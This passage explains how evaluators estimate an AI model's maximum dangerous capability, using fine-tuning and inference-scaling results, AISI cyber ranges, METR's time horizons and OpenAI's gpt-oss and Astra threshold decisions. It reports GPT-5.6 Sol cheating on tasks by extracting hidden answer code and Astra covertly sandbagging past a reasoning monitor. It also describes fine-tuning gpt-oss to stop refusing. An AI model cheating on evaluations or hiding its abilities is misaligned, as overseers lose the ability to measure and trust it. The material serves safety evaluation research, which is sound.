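The pattern for D was built into the example, but Donoway and colleagues derive a similar curve from a toy model. A task consists of K equally common concepts, and the model learns a concept as soon as it sees one example of it, which lowers the cost of later examples of that concept by Δ bits. After n examples, with u = n/K,

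EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

With 100 concepts and Δ = 2 bits, the EDL per example peaks at about 0.6 bits after 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the concepts. It then falls while the total EDL approaches 200 bits.

The same formula shows why elicitation and teaching are unlikely to separate cleanly. If the model has already learned 90 of the 100 concepts, only the other ten contribute. The curve keeps its shape and peaks at the same point, but it is a tenth as high, and the total approaches only 20 bits. The shape suggests teaching and the small total suggests elicitation, and both are right because the model had most of the skill before fine-tuning and learned the rest during it.

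Answer formats can also make teaching look like elicitation. A model may have to learn to begin with "The answer is" as well as how to solve the problem. Because it learns the format quickly, the EDL per example can fall at first even if the task itself is new. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring EDL only on the answer itself.

They use another toy model to explain how a single example can be enough. Suppose a model is unsure which of eight readings of a task is right, and on the first question seven of them give the answer "yes" and one gives "no". If the correct answer is "no", which the model had given a probability of 1/8, seeing it provides 3 bits of information and leaves only one reading. This fits the finding that one written demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

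### What is proved and what researchers have observed

The paper's general theorems apply to any supervised training and do not separate elicitation from teaching. One shows that EDL is on average zero or more, as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse. EDL can be negative if training goes on too long and the model gets worse at new questions. Another theorem shows that EDL divided by n is the difference between the model's average loss during the first pass and its loss at the end. Donoway and colleagues also prove that two training methods can give different EDL values for the same model and data, so comparisons must use the same method.

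The rising and falling curves come from the toy models, which greatly simplify learning, so experiments are needed to show whether real models behave this way. Donoway and colleagues summarise some of their own, on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tasks in arithmetic and reasoning. In the most informative one, they first taught a model multiplication written with an operator sign. A task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. As with password-locked models, the researchers knew the model had the ability because they had put it there.

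*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's "maximum performance" (presumably its best measured score) if the ability is already present. It describes EDL as identifying the predominant kind of learning, which allows for mixed cases.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on as few as 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The model with 32 billion parameters became substantially better at reasoning, but those with 7 billion and 1.5 billion gained little or got worse. Because so few solutions are unlikely to contain the whole skill, the largest model probably had most of it already. But the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that larger models learn more from each example.

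The smaller models got better at predicting held-out text without getting better at reasoning. This shows a weakness of EDL, which counts every improvement in prediction and so would include information that did not help the models solve problems. EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work, and the formula gives no value for a better prompt or scaffold, since neither changes the weights.

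### Recovering a gap by training a few parameters

In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and other co-authors limited the information a model could absorb by training only some of its parameters, chosen at random. They compared the resulting model's score with the original model's score and the score after full fine-tuning.

| Parameters trained | Share of the gap to full fine-tuning recovered |
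|---|---|
| 10–100 | up to 50% |
| thousands to tens of thousands | 95% |

The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, to the share recovered as a function of the number of parameters. The pattern held across tasks and model families, including reasoning models, and with larger inference budgets. They treat their counts as upper bounds on the number needed, and fewer might be enough if the parameters were chosen by a better method than random selection.

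These numbers are tiny for models with billions of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. A complex skill seems unlikely to fit in so little space, so most of the ability was probably in the weights that the researchers did not change. The small number of parameters limits what the model can store from training, but finding the right values may still take many examples and a lot of computation.

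As in the weak-to-strong experiments, these shares would fall if a better fine-tuning procedure raised the ceiling. Full fine-tuning may also teach some of the skill, so the gap may include new ability as well as hidden ability. The researchers claim only that their results offer "a potential route" to telling the two apart.

### Why the difference matters for misuse

A malicious user doesn't care whether a skill was elicited or taught. If 1,000 examples can teach a model to help with an attack, a user who can get those examples can get that help. Testers who left out taught abilities could declare such a model safe. Developers who publish a model's weights therefore have good reason to test for both elicited and taught abilities, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to look for dangerous abilities.

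The distinction still helps predict how much data and computation a user will need. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, since this can take very little of either, while teaching a missing ability requires more information, in a more predictable amount. Suppose that models C and D become dangerous when their average loss falls to 1 bit, which takes one example for C and 572 for D. Someone who can produce only 50 good examples could make C dangerous but not D. Redwood Research similarly treats what people could do with a model as partly a comparison of labour and skills.

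This also suggests a way to keep the maximum finite without first determining what the model already knew. Testers can set a budget of examples and computation and define the maximum as the best performance anyone could reach within it. They still can't observe that maximum, but on a small budget it will differ between a model that has the skill and one that lacks it, even if unlimited training would make the two equal.

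Bits are only a rough guide to the resources a user needs. D's 876 bits are easy to supply if somebody has already published 1,000 solved examples, but hard if a specialist must spend a week in a laboratory on each one. The effort required can also fall after testing. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly brought out latent abilities, sometimes long after a model's release. An old result may also not apply to a newer model. In the multiplication experiment, learning a related skill reduced the information needed for the new task by a factor of 10 to 100, so an ability that users would have to teach to one model may take only a few examples to elicit from its successor.

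## Cyber and agent tests with larger computing budgets

A fine-tuning budget alone doesn't define a model's maximum, because the score also depends on the inference budget. Evaluators usually cap the inference budget to keep tests affordable. If the score would have kept rising without the cap, they have measured only what the model can do within it, and it isn't clear that the model has a maximum.

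### Hacking exercises with 50 million tokens per attempt

Until late 2025 the caps did little harm, because many models got stuck early in a long task and a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own unpublished hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier work during long attempts.

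The newer models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less from the larger budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI shows its results as charts, but it gives an example of the scale: a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, over 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens. Such a curve does not show a maximum below 100%.

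McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, examined where curves like these flatten. For 71 hacking exercises they used results from ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). They also tested six models on five other benchmarks. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, the slope at the end of the curve is

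g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

This is the number of points a tenfold increase in the budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. The researchers treated a curve as flat if g was below 1. On the hacking exercises, all ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. The other benchmarks varied:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points | Curves at the largest budget |
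|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | flat for all six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | mixed |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mixed |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | mixed |

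A small gain can reflect a small increase in budget rather than a flat curve. On TerminalBench, the largest budget was only 37% above the usual one, so the 1.3-point gain amounts to about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget.

### Results on a 32-step simulated network

AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's American counterpart,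 CAISI, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Complete successes | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By August 2026, the most capable American models were completing the network in six or seven out of ten attempts and reaching 28.5 steps on average.

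According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the network with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 20 million would have recorded no complete success, even for a model that succeeds six times in ten with the full budget. They could have seen signs that the budget was too small by counting steps, because the average number of steps was still rising.

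At 100 million tokens, the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as its budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version's curve had flattened at a high average, though below 32 steps. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared, had also flattened, apparently because the model lacked the ability to go further.

A fixed token budget understates capability most on long tasks. AISI found that agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take human experts a minute and millions for tasks that take them an hour. By the same trend, a week's work would take billions. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The smaller budget therefore elicited at most a seventh of the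 maximum, measured in hours. The 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for tracking progress because it makes models comparable and keeps their scores within the range the tasks can measure.

### Success at least once in many attempts

A budget can also pay for several separate attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

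1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. With unlimited attempts, that chance approaches 100% for any model with a nonzero chance per attempt, including one that types at random. As with unlimited fine-tuning, a maximum defined without a budget doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with an average over many tasks can overestimate the benefit of more attempts. Suppose a model averages 2% on 100 tasks. If p is 2% on every task, 100 attempts at each should solve about 87 of them. If the model always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, 100 attempts at each still solve only two. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a model trained for hacking exercises solved 7.7% of one collection in a single attempt and 9.6% in two. The formula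 with p = 7.7% gives 14.8% for two attempts.

A few attempts can easily miss a low success rate. AISI typically makes five attempts per exercise, and a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt fails all five about 90% of the time. In 100 attempts, it would probably succeed at least once.

Whether one success in 100 is a usable ability depends largely on how easily the user can recognise the success. Many hacking exercises ask for a hidden piece of text, so a program can check each answer immediately. A program can also check software that comes with tests by running them. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000, and the user can stop at the first success.

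Without such a check, succeeding at least once can be worthless. A model that guesses on questions with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, but the user learns nothing from it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 13 models in several wordings. They call the share of questions a model got right in at least one wording its "maximum capability", and the share it got right in every wording its "reliable capability". Using the most common result across wordings barely helped. On one test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% with this method. Its user would need some other way to identify the right answer.

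Repeated attempts are also less useful when failure has a price. AISI's 32-step network imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real one might. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% risk that defenders shut the attacker out for good. With p = 2%, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 17%,

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

Making more attempts with the same number of tokens also leaves fewer tokens for each attempt. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing each benchmark's largest budget among ten attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse, probably because the shorter attempts ended too soon.

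### How feedback changes the curve

The scaffold determines whether a model can use extra tokens. Without software that condenses earlier work, a model fills its context window long before it reaches 50 million tokens. A better scaffold or tool can raise the score at every budget and can also keep the score rising at budgets where it would otherwise have leveled off.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of one such change on Humanity's Last Exam. Models could submit up to 999 answers to a question. The software confirmed that it had saved each answer and, in one of two conditions, also reported whether the answer was correct. Resubmitting added 9.3 points without this feedback and 25.2 points with it. Claude Opus 4's score levelled off before 5 million tokens without feedback but was still rising at that point with it, so the plateau reflected a limit of the set-up.

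Some of the additional 16 points may have come from guessing, since models could tell from the feedback when to try another answer. Also, only users who can check answers can get this gain. A programmer can check code by running it, but there is usually no comparable test for an open research question.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR calculated three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time). The values differ in how METR scored attempts where the model cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

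| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest value puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

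METR changed only the scoring rule, yet the highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. When AISI increased tokens twentyfold, the time horizon grew about sevenfold. The comparison is rough because AISI used different tasks and required success 80% of the time. Even so, changing what counts as a success can affect a measured maximum more than a large increase in elicitation does.

The right rule depends on what evaluators want to know. A model that copies the expected answer from the test software has not shown that it could do the work without an answer to copy. But in a security test, finding an unplanned way into a system may be the ability evaluators want to measure, since real attackers don't follow rules.

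METR still made an absolute judgment, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the three time horizons, which could not have settled the question.

### What a flat curve supports

A flat curve is good evidence that more tokens would add little in the same set-up, provided there are enough data behind its last section, but its height is not necessarily the model's maximum. One lucky attempt can decide whether a curve counts as flat. In AISI's 355 attempts (71 exercises with five attempts each), one additional success in the second half of the budget raises the score by 0.28 points, which gives g = 0.94 and a flat curve. Two additional successes give g = 1.9 and a rising curve. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems and 60 attempts per model and condition, a single late success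 gives g = 5.5.

A curve can also be flat because the attempts ended early. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On HealthBench, nearly all attempts ended this way and almost none used the full 10 million tokens, so the flat curve is weak evidence about what a longer search would find. When the researchers divided the budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, though a user would still have to pick out the good answer. The models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, but this isn't visible in the curves because they plot the best answer so far.

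*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rose with larger budgets on a collection of hacking exercises but hardly rose on a test of investigating security incidents. In the second test, agents often used the extra budget for further searches after they had missed a key piece of evidence. A scaffold that made them recheck their early steps might help more than extra tokens did.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that when a model stalls in the 32-step network, the curve doesn't show whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Better memory or planning tools might overcome the second problem even if they don't help with the first.

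A later model can also succeed where an earlier one never did. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a better-defended simulated network with no planted route to a takeover. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 completed attempts, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73 million tokens and cost $168. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

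These successes refute AISI's forecast, but they don't raise Sol's maximum, because the Astra models are different models. The test was also easier than AISI had planned, because a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI regards the results as a minimum for the models' capabilities. Because every completed attempt succeeded, gains from further elicitation could only show up as lower cost, greater speed or success on a harder test.

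Versions of a model that share a name can differ in capability. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network twice as often as the earlier one, and it also solved a second network that the earlier one had never completed. A flat curve is therefore evidence only about the exact version that evaluators tested.

### "95% of the maximum" without a stated budget

In AISI's example, a model might score 30% with 50 million tokens. Suppose no prompt or scaffold could do better with that budget, so the elicitation reached 100% of the maximum. If the score keeps rising by 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles, the same 30% is only 85% of what the model could score with 100 million tokens, which is below the 95% standard, and 60% of what it could score with 660 million.

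As with fine-tuning, evaluators can give "95% of the maximum" a clear meaning by fixing the computing budget, the number of attempts and the rule for success. The fraction then measures how well they used that budget, not what the model could do with a larger one. If they don't state a budget, the phrase makes sense only where performance has levelled off as the budget grows, and only for that version of the model and that set-up.

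The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model with public weights. For $1,000, a user could make 11 attempts with the first or 840 with the second. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which this cost is lowest, because smaller budgets produce few successes and larger ones prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. That budget is sensible for estimating what an attack would normally cost but poor for finding a maximum, since an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more.

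An absolute standard also needs a stated budget, at least when evaluators conclude that a model falls short. To claim with 95% confidence that a model completes a test network in fewer than 1% of attempts at 100 million tokens each, evaluators would need about 300 attempts with no successes. At $85 per attempt, that would cost roughly $25,000. The claim would still not cover an attacker who could use a billion tokens per attempt.

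## OpenAI's threshold decisions on gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators need many failed attempts or a good argument to show that a model is below a danger level, and a company preparing a release may have only weeks to produce either. OpenAI has described in some detail how it judged the danger levels of gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra. In August 2025 it concluded that gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download, would stay below its "High" danger level even if an attacker fine-tuned them. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

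### Three possible verdicts on a threshold

Let E again be the elicited score, M the maximum and T the threshold. Let g be the largest elicitation gap that testers cannot rule out, so that M is at most E + g. The examples in the table use T = 50 points.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | E ≥ T | E = 55, whatever g is |
| Not reached | E + g < T | E = 42 and g = 5, so M is at most 47 |
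| Cannot rule out | E < T ≤ E + g | E = 42 and g = 12, so M could be 54 |

A finding of "reached" needs no estimate of g, but "not reached" requires g to be smaller than the safety margin T − E. "Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, so that finding can change even if the model doesn't. Further elicitation may push E past T, or a thorough search that finds nothing may justify a smaller estimate of g.

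### Simulating an attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI would have learned little about misuse from testing gpt-oss as released. The model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing and to perform better at harmful tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in both ways before its release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

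The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This standard defines elicitation effort by what a particular kind of user could do, and the researchers used it to support a verdict about an absolute level of capability.

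OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with a web browser and a mixture of specialist questions. They added training on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises in a command-line environment and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

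The main comparison model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They published most scores as charts, so the table gives the comparisons in words.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
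|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | 1 point higher | similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | lower | clearly higher |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
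| Professional hacking exercises | lower | not compared |
| Five simulated networks | both 0% without hints | not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and browsing the web. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of 20% on the long-answer questions but still scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning brought no statistically clear gain. The model had never refused these exercises, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several proposed actions, but none of their additional methods added more than four points.

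Many of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. Wallace and colleagues thought this explained why more cyber training had not helped, since gpt-oss already had extensive general training as an agent. But under METR's 2024 guidelines, a hasty, unchecked answer counts as a spurious failure, which a better scaffold might fix. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones have raised scores elsewhere.

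They also estimated what persistence alone could achieve. Their formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts,

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

adds an exponent α to the usual one, because a model that fails once is likely to fail again in the same way. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably would not.

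### From "no better than o3" to "below High"

The argument holds only if OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High is correct, the tests measure what matters for the danger, and the assumed attacker could not get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders, reviewed the work and, according to OpenAI, concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring gpt-oss to High.

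The premises are stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A model that cannot get through a simple simulated network without hints lacks skills an autonomous attack would need, so the margin was probably wide. In biology, o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four tests, all except ProtocolQA, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so the safety margin was roughly the distance from o3 to the threshold, a figure OpenAI did not publish.

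OpenAI also did not publish an estimate of g. Wallace and colleagues write that they "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation". Their training data were small and contained no examples of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker). They had also removed hazardous biological material from the model's original training data, and an attacker could put some of it back. One comparison suggests that this would not help quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biological data and did no better on biology after the same anti-refusal training.

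Taking the most common answer from several agents on each question did not help either. This is weak evidence about larger computing budgets in general, because a vote among short answers doesn't test what one long attempt could achieve.

### Adding little danger and being below a danger level

OpenAI also claimed that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. A comparative claim like this can be true of a model above the threshold if an equally dangerous one is already public, and false of a model well below it if everything else available is much weaker.

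Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities. This bias makes gpt-oss appear to add more than it did, which strengthens the claim that it added little. It doesn't support the claim that gpt-oss was below High, because that claim depends on gpt-oss's own maximum.

The researchers warn against relying on comparisons alone. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, the best open model scores 40, and every new release adds 3. After four releases the best open model scores 52, which is above the threshold, even though no single release added more than 3 points.

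### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025) read an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

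Some of the advice changed the results. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, then reran the evaluation on every model. The training on faulty protocols was also a response to METR's recommendation to use data more like ProtocolQA.

METR was less satisfied with the threshold. It had urgently recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR classed the recommendation as only partially addressed.

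METR's review also did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what attackers could do with more resources than OpenAI assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the result, which others could then misuse. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its statement to OpenAI for approval. It says it changed no conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the published study and a confidential draft.

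### What changed between the two statements about Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out the Critical level. It gave no scores. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

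OpenAI acted on this verdict without waiting for a firmer one. It tightened its security controls, extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI still referred to "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the final verdict on 1 September. The definition of Critical had not changed, and OpenAI attributed the new verdict to further evidence and tests. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two zero-days of its own.

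The most direct evidence came from trials on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received a goal, the source code and common research tools. It ran in OpenAI's standard Codex harness with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

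After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this browser build lacked some of the protections in the official release and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI thus needed less specialised elicitation to show that Astra had reached a threshold than to argue that gpt-oss had not. A standard harness was enough for Astra, but someone had to check that its success was genuine. If the experts had accepted the first browser attack, they would have credited Astra with defeating protections that were not there. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited another that it remembered.

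### How many hardened systems are "many"?

A single demonstration can prove that Astra can break into a particular browser, but the first condition for Critical refers to many systems and all levels of severity. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The detailed trials OpenAI published covered one browser and one operating system, so it takes judgment to conclude from them that Astra can do the same to many systems. OpenAI withheld the names of both because they might still be vulnerable.

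The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and reported mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involve attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database system and on a mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser challenge ran with a major layer of protection switched off.

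The failures in Irregular's tests make it less certain how widely the ability extends, but they don't invalidate the successes in OpenAI's tests. The targets were different, the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra web access, while Irregular's tests ran without public internet access.

AISI's December results on a simulated network with no planted route independently support the second condition. Mathur reports AISI's view that the Astra models can take over a simulated hardened company network on their own. The test did not require the models to break into the network first or avoid its defenders, as an outside attacker would have to.

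### Astra's "not reached" verdict in biology

OpenAI also concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology, where that level covers helping experts create dangerous new threats. It used four prediction tasks as stand-ins, and Astra missed the indicative threshold on all of them. For a test where higher scores are better, the maximum is below T only if the elicitation reached more than E/T of it. The table applies this to three of the tasks. The calculation doesn't work for the fourth, which asks how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve, because lower scores are better.

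| Task | Astra's best score | Threshold | Share of the maximum the test must have exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus variants used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 | 88% |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | 60% |

These are shares of a score, not of biological ability, but they show how much the verdict depends on assumptions. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability. This caveat does not affect the Critical verdict in cybersecurity, but it weakens the verdict in biology.

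Sandbagging affects the two verdicts just as unequally. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, about 81% of its normal score. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. If a model hid the same share of its ability on the gene-therapy task, a measured score of 0.528 would imply a true score of 0.65, which is above the threshold. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not whether it tends to do so without instruction.

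Refusals are easier to adjust for. On the test of tacit biological knowledge, which belongs to the lower High level, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. That is the most Astra could have scored without refusals if its other answers stayed the same, but a better elicitation method might also have improved those answers. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and acknowledged that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

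### Who chooses the effort and the threshold

In both decisions, OpenAI chose how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, where to set the threshold and which tests to count. A developer that wants a "not reached" verdict could try less hard or set the threshold higher, and an outsider who sees only the final scores might not notice. A "reached" verdict that restricts the developer's own product is less suspect, though a reputation for unmatched capability can also help its business.

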